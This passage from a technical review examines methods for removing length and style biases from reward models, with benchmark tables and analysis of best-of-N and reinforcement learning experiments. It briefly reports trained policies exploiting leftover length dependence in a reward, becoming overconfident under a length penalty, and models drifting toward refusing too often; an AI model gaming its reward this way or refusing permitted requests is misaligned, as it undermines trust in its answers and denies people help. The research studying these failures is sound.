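Fein and colleagues' measurements only partly support this expectation. They trained linear classifiers on the representations to separate answers by length or by style, where a score of 0.5 means guessing and 1 means perfect separation. The classifiers scored 0.84 to 1.00 for length but only 0.66 to 0.85 for style, so style is less clearly linear. After the team removed one direction, the style scores fell to between 0.53 and 0.62, so a second linear edit would have little left to remove, and any remaining bias would have to be nonlinear. They don't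 report how rewards change when they remove a style direction, so their expectation is reasonable but untested.

If they are right, projecting out a direction typical of Gemma-2-9b-it-SimPO would leave much of that model's excess reward in place. CHARM is better suited to this problem, called model preference bias, because retraining can change more than one direction. But its constant offset can't reflect a style bonus that varies from prompt to prompt.

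The ten language models included plain Gemma-2-9b-it, with correlations between −0.23 and 0.05, but no SimPO model. These correlations show no sign that reward models generally give Gemma's style higher scores, which fits CHARM's finding that plain Gemma was only mildly overrated.

### CIRM: editing individual neurons

In *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention*, Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida (2026) edit neurons throughout the network instead of the final representation. Their method, CIRM, targets five features: length, paragraph breaks, exclamation marks, bold text, and the share of an answer's words that also appear in the prompt.

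CIRM measures how strongly each neuron's activation correlates with each feature across 500 RewardBench cases. It selects the neurons with the highest and lowest correlations and sets each one to its median activation whenever the reward model scores an answer. These activations are then the same for every answer, so any difference in scores must come from the rest of the network. The selected neurons were mostly in early layers, which suggests that reward models pick up formatting before they process much of the meaning.

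The team tested CIRM on two reward models, FsfairX and a 2-billion-parameter version of GRM, and compared it with the fixed length penalty and LOWESS. These are the results on RM-Bench.

| Reward model and correction | Easy | Hard | Overall |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| FsfairX, none | 88.4% | 49.8% | 71.3% |
| FsfairX, fixed penalty | 82.4% | 59.6% | 73.0% |
| FsfairX, LOWESS | 59.6% | 80.1% | 71.3% |
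| FsfairX, CIRM | 89.0% | 49.0% | 71.2% |
| GRM, none | 86.7% | 45.7% | 68.0% |
| GRM, fixed penalty | 84.0% | 51.3% | 68.9% |
| GRM, LOWESS | 69.5% | 67.0% | 68.9% |
| GRM, CIRM | 86.2% | 47.6% | 68.6% |

LOWESS worked as intended on GRM, where easy and hard accuracy became almost equal. On FsfairX it overcorrected. Before LOWESS, the model was 39 points more accurate when style favoured the correct answer, and afterwards it was 20 points more accurate when style favoured the wrong one. Overall accuracy didn't change.

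CIRM avoids this trade-off, as Shinoda and colleagues emphasise, but it also changed very little. It edited 1.7% of GRM's neurons and less than 0.1% of FsfairX's. When FsfairX labelled answers for DPO, it chose the longer answer in 63.2% of pairs without CIRM and 63.4% with it. For GRM, the share fell from 54.9% to 51.7%. The unedited neurons presumably still carried plenty of information about length.

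The paper's main result comes from training Llama 3 and Gemma 2 with these labels. CIRM raised the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval by 0.4 to 4.4 points in all four combinations of policy and reward model. The trained models performed about as well as models trained on labels from a 70-billion-parameter reward model. Matching them took only a modest improvement, because models trained on labels from the unedited small reward models were already within four points.

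The fixed penalty produced higher length-controlled win rates than CIRM in all four cases, but it lowered the plain win rate every time, while CIRM raised it in three. The experiment also independently tested LOWESS. With FsfairX's labels, LOWESS raised the length-controlled win rate by 5.3 points for both policy models, a smaller gain than the 9.6 and 6.7 points Huang and colleagues had reported for the same pairings.

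### BiasReducer: choosing edits for each dataset

A developer who removes a length direction has to know in advance that length is the problem and which answers reveal it. *HARVE* (Liu, Bo and colleagues, June 2026) instead finds directions from pairs in which the reward model preferred a flawed answer to a good one, then edits the reward head with the formula above. RM-Mistral-7B's accuracy on RM-Bench's hard comparisons rose from 44% to 65%, even though the flawed answers in the training pairs were about as long as the good ones.

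That edit used a strength of 2.5. A strength of 1 removes a direction's effect on the head's score, and anything higher reverses the effect. At 2.5, a feature that used to add one point subtracts 1.5 points. Such a reversal also raises accuracy on a test made up of hard comparisons, where the wrong answer always has more of the style in question.

*BIASREDUCER* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, September 2026), a method with the same lead author, automates the choice of edits. It covers seven attributes: length, verbosity, formatting, emojis and exclamation marks, confidence, hedging and sycophancy. The method has three steps.

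1. It trains a small network, called an encoder, to produce one number for each attribute from the reward model's representations. For length, this number has to follow differences in word count and also rise or fall when another version of an answer is deliberately longer or shorter.
2. It calculates the direction C in which representations vary with that number, and edits the head along it: w_new = w − λ · (w · C)/(C · C) · C. This is the same edit as before, with λ as its strength. From 12 values of λ between 0.125 and 2, it takes the one that changes rewards most without lowering accuracy by more than two points on 13,172 held-out preference pairs.
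3. For a new dataset, it ranks the attributes by how strongly the rewards vary with each one and how much each edit would change the rewards. One version of BiasReducer applies only the top-ranked edit, and the other combines up to four. Neither uses information about which answers people preferred.

The second step measures C on ordinary answers, and the good ones may also be longer. Fein and colleagues avoid this problem by comparing only correct answers, while BiasReducer relies on its accuracy limit to prevent too much damage.

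The step also favours strong edits. At a λ of 1 the reward no longer correlates with the attribute, but the method uses a larger λ if the accuracy limit allows it. For one Skywork model on arena data, it chose a λ of 1.5 for length, which on its own turns a preference for length into a penalty half as large.

### Results on Arena-StyleConflict

To test BiasReducer on human votes, Liu and colleagues built Arena-StyleConflict from the 140,000 conversations that LMArena (2025) collected between April and July of that year. They kept English, single-turn conversations that didn't involve code and had a clear winner. From these, they kept only pairs in which the voter chose the shorter answer, and the longer one was at least 1.3 times as long and had at least as much markdown. The final set has 1,000 pairs.

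| Reward model | Original | One edit | Up to four edits |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Skywork V2 (Qwen3 1.7B) | 22.90% | 39.25% | 39.65% |
| GRM-3B | 36.20% | 42.15% | 43.55% |
| Mistral-7B | 20.30% | 51.65% | 56.05% |
| InternLM2-7B | 50.70% | 67.00% | 69.55% |
| GRM-8B | 34.10% | 42.50% | 45.15% |
| Average | 32.84% | 48.51% | 50.79% |

Mistral-7B improved most, from 20.3% to 56.05%. For comparison, the team retrained each reward model on extra preference pairs designed to reduce bias, which raised the average to only 37.6%.

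Combining up to four edits also raised average accuracy on RM-Bench's hard comparisons from 52.5% to 60.8%, and on JudgeBiasBench from 67.0% to 73.9%. JudgeBiasBench tests whether superficial qualities such as length, an authoritative tone or flattery can mislead a judge.

### Accuracy on ordinary arena votes

On Arena-StyleConflict, always picking the shorter answer would score 100%, and random guessing would score 50%. Any shift towards shorter, plainer answers raises the score, whether or not the reward model gets better at recognising what people like. The edited models average 50.8%, which is about what a model would score if it had no length preference and couldn't judge content.

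Liu and colleagues report no results for ordinary arena pairs, in which the longer answer often wins. If voters choose the longer answer in 60% of pairs with a large difference in length, Mistral-7B's gain of 36 points applies only to the other 40%. Its overall accuracy would fall if the edits lowered its accuracy by more than 24 points (36 × 40/60) on the pairs where the longer answer won.

A loss of that size is possible. In the CIRM experiments, LOWESS raised FsfairX's hard accuracy by 30 points but lowered its easy accuracy by 29. All three of BiasReducer's benchmarks focus on cases where a superficial feature favors the worse response, so they would not reveal such a loss.

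The two-point limit gives some protection. It appears to have held back the edit to GRM-8B, which gained 8 points on Arena-StyleConflict but would have gained 22 from a single edit at full strength. So the edits that help most on style conflicts can also do the most harm elsewhere. But the team measured the limit on Skywork's preference data, so it protects accuracy on arena votes only if length and quality are related similarly in both datasets.

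The missing test of whether the edited models agree with voters more often overall would be easy to run. The same 140,000 conversations include the pairs that Liu and colleagues filtered out because the voter had chosen the longer answer, so the models could be scored on those pairs and the ones they kept, in their natural proportions.

### Training with the edited reward head

Liu and colleagues also used the edited Mistral-7B reward model to train two policy models on prompts from the arena. They used Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a reinforcement learning algorithm that compares the rewards of several answers to the same prompt. Claude Sonnet 5 then judged each policy's answers to 100 new prompts, with instructions to ignore style when rating quality.

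| Policy and reward model | Unnecessarily verbose | Average words | Quality (1–10) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-4B, before training | 53% | 274 | 4.24 |
| Qwen3-4B, original reward | 74% | 331 | 4.29 |
| Qwen3-4B, edited reward | 58% | 285 | 4.53 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, before training | 66% | 301 | 3.85 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, original reward | 70% | 318 | 4.02 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, edited reward | 55% | 291 | 4.01 |

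The original reward model made both policies wordier. With the edited one, Qwen's answers grew by only 11 words and Llama's became 10 words shorter. The edit lowered the share of unnecessarily verbose answers by 16 percentage points for Qwen and 15 for Llama, in each case a little over two standard errors. Quality was the same for Llama and slightly higher for Qwen. The share of sycophantic answers also fell, from 8% to 4% for Qwen and from 11% to 3% for Llama.

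This is better evidence for BiasReducer than the benchmark scores, because a reward model that had simply learned to prefer short answers would probably have lowered quality or cut length much further. But the evidence comes from only one reward model and one comparison per policy. The judge also marked answers for unsupported confidence, but the published training results omit that measure. It would have been useful because Lamparth and colleagues found that a length penalty in GRPO made a policy's answers shorter but more overconfident.

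## Calibrated reward models under best-of-N selection and reinforcement learning

Best-of-N sampling and reinforcement learning compare answers to the same prompt. LOWESS calibration estimates the typical reward at each length from answers to all prompts together, then subtracts it. It can therefore remove the overall correlation between reward and length while leaving, or even creating, a length bias among answers to the same prompt.

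### How a pooled correction creates a bias

Suppose a reward model scores two answers to each of two prompts.

| Prompt | Length in tokens | Reward | Reward minus 0.005 per token |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Define inflation | 100 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Define inflation | 120 | 1 | 0.4 |
| Explain what causes inflation | 500 | 3 | 0.5 |
| Explain what causes inflation | 520 | 3 | 0.4 |

Length makes no difference to the reward within either prompt. The pooled correlation between length and reward is still 0.999, because the second prompt has both longer answers and higher rewards. The best-fitting line through the four points rises by about 0.005 points per token, and subtracting it reduces the pooled correlation almost to zero. But the longer answer to each prompt now scores 0.1 points less than the shorter one, so best-of-two sampling would pick the shorter answer both times.

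The gap in rewards between the two prompts may not mean anything, since training determines rewards only up to a shift for each prompt. Adding two points to the rewards of both answers to the first prompt would flatten the pooled trend, and the correction would then subtract nothing. So the size of a pooled correction depends partly on these arbitrary shifts.

The remedy is to subtract each prompt's average reward and length from those of its answers before estimating the trend. In the example, every centred reward is zero, so there is no trend to remove. Lamparth and colleagues recommend this centring for linear corrections. It requires several answers to each prompt, which best-of-N sampling and most reinforcement learning already produce.

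CHARM avoids the problem because its offset depends only on the difference between two answers to the same prompt, so any shift they share cancels out. The arena's style control regression avoids it for the same reason.

### Choosing the best of 64 answers

Lamparth and colleagues tested two published corrections, LOWESS and the linear probe, under best-of-N sampling. The probe removes a length direction from a reward model's internal representations. They used the same five reward models that Fein and colleagues had used to develop the probe. Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct wrote 64 answers to each prompt from AlpacaEval and GSM8K. The team fitted both corrections on some of the prompts, then had each corrected reward model choose the best answer to each remaining prompt, 512 from AlpacaEval and 807 from GSM8K.

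On AlpacaEval, LOWESS cut the average absolute pooled correlation from 0.316 to 0.037. The next table gives the within-prompt correlations. The length-adjusted win rates compare the answers the corrected reward model chose with those the original chose, so 50% means no change.

| Reward model, AlpacaEval | Correlation: original | LOWESS | Probe | Win rate: LOWESS | Probe |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
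| DeBERTa | 0.168 | 0.048 | 0.005 | 50.4% | 54.4% |
| AllenAI (Llama 3.1 8B) | −0.061 | −0.099 | −0.011 | 48.7% | 46.2% |
| Skywork V2 (Llama 3.1 8B) | 0.134 | −0.065 | 0.087 | 50.1% | 51.5% |
| Skywork V2 (Qwen3 8B) | 0.065 | −0.138 | 0.032 | 48.2% | 51.7% |
| Skywork V2 (Qwen3 0.6B) | 0.088 | −0.228 | 0.041 | 51.2% | 51.8% |

LOWESS worked well on DeBERTa, the oldest reward model and the one with the strongest bias toward long answers. After the correction, all four newer models gave higher scores to short answers, and three of them had a stronger within-prompt correlation than before.

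On GSM8K, the last three columns show how often the chosen answer was correct.

| Reward model, GSM8K | Correlation: original | LOWESS | Probe | Accuracy: original | LOWESS | Probe |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeBERTa | 0.297 | 0.015 | −0.005 | 32.8% | 32.3% | 36.4% |
| AllenAI (Llama 3.1 8B) | 0.030 | 0.146 | 0.001 | 71.5% | 67.9% | 71.3% |
| Skywork V2 (Llama 3.1 8B) | 0.022 | 0.112 | −0.007 | 68.3% | 68.3% | 68.5% |
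| Skywork V2 (Qwen3 8B) | −0.005 | 0.134 | −0.008 | 71.9% | 71.3% | 71.9% |
| Skywork V2 (Qwen3 0.6B) | −0.024 | 0.074 | −0.013 | 65.8% | 66.2% | 65.7% |

Here the newer models had almost no length bias until LOWESS introduced a preference for long answers. This shift is the opposite of the one on AlpacaEval, probably because of the pooled trend. Harder maths problems need longer solutions and tend to get lower rewards, so the trend falls with length, and subtracting it raises the scores of long answers. On AlpacaEval, prompts that call for long answers probably get higher rewards, as in the inflation example.

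Most effects on the chosen answers were small. On AlpacaEval, LOWESS made the answers significantly worse for two reward models and better for two, and every result was within two points of 50%. The largest loss was on GSM8K, where the AllenAI model's accuracy fell by 3.6 points, or about 29 problems.

The probe did better overall. It reduced the average absolute within-prompt correlation from 0.103 to 0.035 on AlpacaEval and from 0.076 to 0.007 on GSM8K, and it improved the chosen AlpacaEval answers for four of the five reward models. But with the AllenAI model it won only 46.2% of comparisons, the worst result in the table, even though that model's correlation had moved almost to zero. Removing the within-prompt correlation therefore doesn't guarantee better answers. Some of the AllenAI model's mild length penalty may have been justified, or the edit may have also removed other useful information.

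The comparison favours the probe in two ways. The team fitted it to long and short answers to the same prompt, the same contrast that the within-prompt correlation measures. Three of the five authors had helped develop the probe.

LOWESS ran with standard settings not tuned for these reward models, including a γ of 1, which subtracts the whole trend. Interpolating between the original and corrected correlations suggests that on AlpacaEval a γ of about 0.7 would have suited Skywork's Llama-based model and about 0.3 its two Qwen-based ones. On GSM8K, any positive γ would have strengthened the correlation for the AllenAI model and Skywork's Llama-based one. Tuning would require using within-prompt data to choose a separate γ for each reward model and each kind of prompt. A developer who has that data could fit a centred trend instead.

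These results are consistent with the gains that Huang and colleagues obtained with DPO, where they also used LOWESS-calibrated scores to rank answers to the same prompt. Training on the original scores of their two reward models had made answers much longer, so those models evidently had a strong within-prompt length bias. Pooled calibration seems to help when that bias is strong, as it did with DeBERTa, and to fail when there is little of it to remove.

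### A length penalty in reinforcement learning

Best-of-N sampling can choose only among answers that the policy model already writes, whereas reinforcement learning changes what it writes. Lamparth and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct with GRPO, using Skywork's Llama-based reward model and a fixed penalty on length:

reward = reward model's score − λ · tokens/100

The experiment used three values of λ (0, 4 and 8), with four training runs for each that differed only in random seed. At λ = 8, an answer lost eight points for every additional 100 tokens. Each run lasted 600 steps on prompts from UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset, and answers were limited to 256 tokens.

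The team then tested the policies on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, and TriviaQA, a set of factual questions without answer choices. For each TriviaQA question, the policy also gave a probability that its answer was right.

| | Before training | λ = 0 | λ = 4 | λ = 8 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Average length in tokens | 192 | 204 | 188 | 170 |
| MMLU accuracy | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.62 |
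| TriviaQA accuracy | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.52 | 0.41 |
| Average stated confidence | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.84 |
| Chance that a right answer has higher stated confidence than a wrong one | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.65 |

Training without the penalty left accuracy and confidence nearly unchanged, so the penalty must have caused the later changes. At λ = 8, the policy was wrong more often, more confident, and worse at indicating which answers to trust. The steady MMLU score suggests it hadn't lost the underlying knowledge.

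Lamparth and colleagues call this bias substitution, in which suppressing one bias pushes the trained model towards another. Their explanation is that expressions of doubt take up tokens and lower the reward. Fein and colleagues had found that all five of their reward models preferred a wrong answer stated directly to the same answer with uncertainty expressed. A length penalty gives the policy a further incentive to omit such expressions. The explanation is plausible, but Lamparth and colleagues didn't test whether the reward model's preference for confidence caused the change.

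Accuracy fell by 0.15 while confidence rose by only 0.04, so most of the extra overconfidence came from the policy being wrong more often. The experiment is weaker evidence that the training pressure moved from length to confidence than that a strong length penalty can make factual answers less accurate.

The penalty was also stronger than the length bias required. At a λ of 4, answers were already slightly shorter than before training, and TriviaQA accuracy was 0.52, with a 95% interval from 0.47 to 0.57 that includes the original 0.56. Lamparth and colleagues regard this as an intermediate stage that four seeds were too few to confirm, but the result is equally consistent with a moderate penalty doing little harm. At a λ of 8, the interval runs from 0.29 to 0.52, so accuracy clearly fell, but by an uncertain amount.

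The experiment covers one policy, one reward model and one training set, and a single AI judge graded the TriviaQA answers. The team didn't count refusals but argues that they are unlikely to explain the results. The experiment tested a fixed penalty rather than LOWESS or the probe, and nobody appears to have published the same measurements for those two methods.

A length penalty could also affect sycophancy. Lamparth and colleagues analysed 14,375 answers from eight language models to people whom Reddit users had judged to be in the wrong. Answers that endorsed the person's behaviour were 125 characters shorter on average, after adjusting for the model and the prompt. When the same models gave a separate one-word verdict, siding with the person was not reliably associated with length. In the GRPO runs, the policy's tendency to abandon correct answers when a user questioned them did not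 change significantly.

The same kind of correction can have different side effects. In *The Energy Loss Phenomenon in RLHF* (2025), Miao, Zhang and colleagues trained three policies with PPO and a fixed length penalty. Answer quality still declined late in training, and the remaining problem was that the policies were too cautious and refused too often. A developer who checked only for overconfidence would have missed this problem.

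### Corrections that improved the trained policy

Some corrections for length have improved policies in reinforcement learning. Lamparth and colleagues describe two PPO runs by Bu and colleagues. In the first, Bu and colleagues balanced the training data so that longer answers were not preferred more often. The resulting policy wrote 125 tokens on average, down from 198 before PPO, and it won 25% of comparisons with a policy trained on ordinary rewards and lost 45%. In the second, they used their own method, which kept a reward for length on prompts that seemed to call for it. That policy won 37% of comparisons and lost 28%, and its answers averaged 228 tokens, compared with 261 for the policy trained on ordinary rewards.

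Zhao, Cai and colleagues got more consistent results in *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (2026). They fitted a curve to the relationship between reward and length, much as LOWESS does, and trained the reward model to remove that relationship. Length-controlled win rates rose and answers became shorter in all seven settings they reported, including best-of-N sampling, DPO and GRPO. This suggests that a length correction can remain effective through training, but neither team measured confidence.

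### Results from late 2026

As of December 2026, no one appears to have published a reply to *Reward Bias Substitution* or an independent replication of its experiments. Three papers from that autumn report related problems in training models to reason.

Li and colleagues used their critic, a network that predicts whether a maths answer will be correct, as the only reward in reinforcement learning. With the raw score, the policy learned to stop reasoning, because the critic scored long answers lower even when they were correct. Correcting the score for length helped, but the policy still exploited whatever dependence on length was left. The strength of the correction determined whether its answers became longer or shorter.

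Converting the corrected score into a pass-or-fail reward worked. Answers above a threshold received 1 and all others received 0, so raising the score of an answer that already passed no longer increased the reward. A policy trained with this reward matched one trained on verified labels. Like the length correction, setting the threshold requires a sample of answers whose correctness is known.

*Think Twice* (2026), a technical report on the model Metis-1.6, identifies a flaw in rewarding answers for being shorter than others in the same group. The reward was 0 for a wrong answer, 1 for a correct answer no longer than the median correct one, and 0.5 for a longer correct answer. The training algorithm reinforces answers that score above their group's average. If 90% of a group is correct and half of those answers are short, the average reward is 0.9 × 0.75, or about 0.68. A long correct answer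 therefore scores below average, and training makes it less likely. With these rewards, this happens whenever more than two thirds of the group is correct.

*A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026) compares three ways to limit the length of a model's hidden reasoning while training it against an AI judge. Rewarding the shortest reasoning reduced it to nothing. A target that penalised both shorter and longer reasoning cut its length by 60% but lowered the model's score on AIME, a mathematics competition, by more than 25 points. The developers settled on a one-sided penalty, which preserved quality. None of these three papers tested a reward model trained on human preferences, but all found that a reasonable-looking length term could produce bad policies.

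### Why a fixed test set can't settle the question

Developers usually check a correction to a reward model by scoring a fixed set of answers, as RewardBench and RM-Bench do. Lamparth and colleagues prove that no such check can reliably distinguish a successful correction from one that overcorrects or replaces the original bias with another, even when the true quality of every answer is known.

The proof constructs four cases that are identical on the test set and end differently after training. Each answer has a length, a level of expressed confidence and a quality, all measured in standard deviations from the average. People care only about quality, but the reward model adds up all three:

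reward = length + confidence + quality

The correction removes length:

corrected reward = confidence + quality

The three properties are unrelated in the test set. Every measurement on this set shows that the reward model has stopped rewarding length.

The four cases share this reward model, correction and test set. They differ only in the starting policy, and specifically in how the three properties go together in the answers it tends to write. If a policy's long answers are also its better ones, rewarding length had been improving quality indirectly, and the correction ends that. With β, the weight on the drift penalty, set to 1, the effects of the correction are

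change in confidence = −(correlation of length with confidence)

change in quality = −(correlation of length with quality)

| Starting policy | Length and confidence | Length and quality | Change in confidence | Change in quality | Outcome |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 0 | −0.5 | 0 | +0.5 | Success |
| B | 0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | +0.5 | Better answers, with a side effect |
| C | 0.5 | 0.1 | −0.5 | −0.1 | Harmful substitution |
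| D | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | Overcorrection |

The second and third columns are correlations in the starting policy's answers. The proof allows any small positive number where the table has 0.1.

The paper counts any change in an irrelevant feature as substitution, including the fall in confidence for policy C. That label is questionable because a reward model that over-rewards confidence had been raising it artificially, so a fall could be an improvement. The proof doesn't depend on this label. If length and confidence had a correlation of −0.5, confidence would rise by 0.5. It also rose in the GRPO runs, but by less.

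The theorem shows that fixed tests can mislead, but it doesn't show how often they do. Lamparth and colleagues cite a more encouraging result from Wen, Lou and colleagues (2025). *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* describes ten reward models trained with different amounts of label error. The models' RewardBench accuracy had a rank correlation of 0.75 with the quality of best-of-N results and 0.61 with the quality of PPO results. A fixed test can therefore detect a generally bad reward model, but is much less suited to detecting a side effect of one correction.

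The proof also relies on the test answers differing from the policy's own. If the starting policy generated the test answers, a developer could weight each one by e^(r/β), the factor by which training would change its probability, and estimate the outcome of training without running it. This estimate becomes unreliable when training favours answers that the starting policy rarely generates.

### The evidence that would settle it

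Lamparth and colleagues ask anyone who claims to have removed a bias to do the following:

1. Use the corrected reward model for best-of-N sampling or a short training run, and measure the quality of the resulting answers with a judge that doesn't share the reward model's criteria.
2. Measure at least the length, confidence and sycophancy of those answers, even if the correction targets only one of them.
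3. Report the standard deviation of the rewards before and after the correction, because a change in scale alters training.
4. Repeat the test with at least two starting policies of different lineages.
5. If quality falls, try weaker versions of the correction. If one of them improves quality, the original was too strong. If none does, the correction has probably removed something useful.

Passing these tests rules out substitution only among the features that a developer measures, so the policy could still have moved towards an unmeasured one.

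None of the 30 published works in the paper's survey provides all the evidence needed. In five, quality fell in at least one setting, though for LOWESS and the probe that result comes from the best-of-64 test, not the original papers. Another 12 report better answers after selection or training but don't track enough other features to rule out substitution. The remaining 13 don't isolate the effect of the correction on a policy's answers.

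The result is a fair criticism of how researchers test corrections, but it doesn't show that most corrections fail. Most of these works appeared before anyone proposed this standard. The GRPO experiment has only one starting policy, which is enough to demonstrate a failure, but showing that a correction works would require more.

The survey contains one clear sign that correcting one bias can introduce another. When Wang and colleagues reweighted preference pairs to improve accuracy on RM-Bench's hard comparisons, accuracy fell by 44 points on the easy comparisons for harmless requests that can look unsafe. The reweighting had reduced the influence of pairs in which a long, helpful answer beat a short refusal, so the reward model began to favour refusals. Wang and colleagues did not train a policy with this reward model, so it is unknown whether the policy would also have learned to favour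 refusals.

### Applying the criteria to CHARM

The paper doesn't include CHARM among the 30 works or cite it elsewhere. CHARM doesn't target a named feature such as length, so the formal account of single corrections doesn't directly cover it. But classifying outcomes requires only the policy trained with the original reward model and the one trained with the calibrated model, and Zhu and colleagues have both.

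CHARM's DPO test meets part of the first requirement, but IFEval measures only one aspect of quality and the gain was close to the sampling error. The published results don't include the length, confidence or sycophancy of the trained policy's answers, the spread of the rewards before and after calibration, or a second starting policy. At best, CHARM belongs with the 12 works that report an improvement without ruling out substitution.

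After calibration, CHARM's labels favoured answers with fewer emojis and less bold text, but they favoured longer answers as much as before. A policy trained on such rewards would gain less from formatting but just as much from length, so its answers could become plainer and longer.

A best-of-64 test would be a way to find out without much computation. For each of 500 prompts, the original and calibrated versions of Skywork could each choose among 64 answers from each of two unrelated policies. That takes 64,000 answers, compared with the 40,000 that CHARM's calibration already requires. If the calibrated version chose longer or more confident answers than the original, but not better ones, calibration would have replaced one bias with another.
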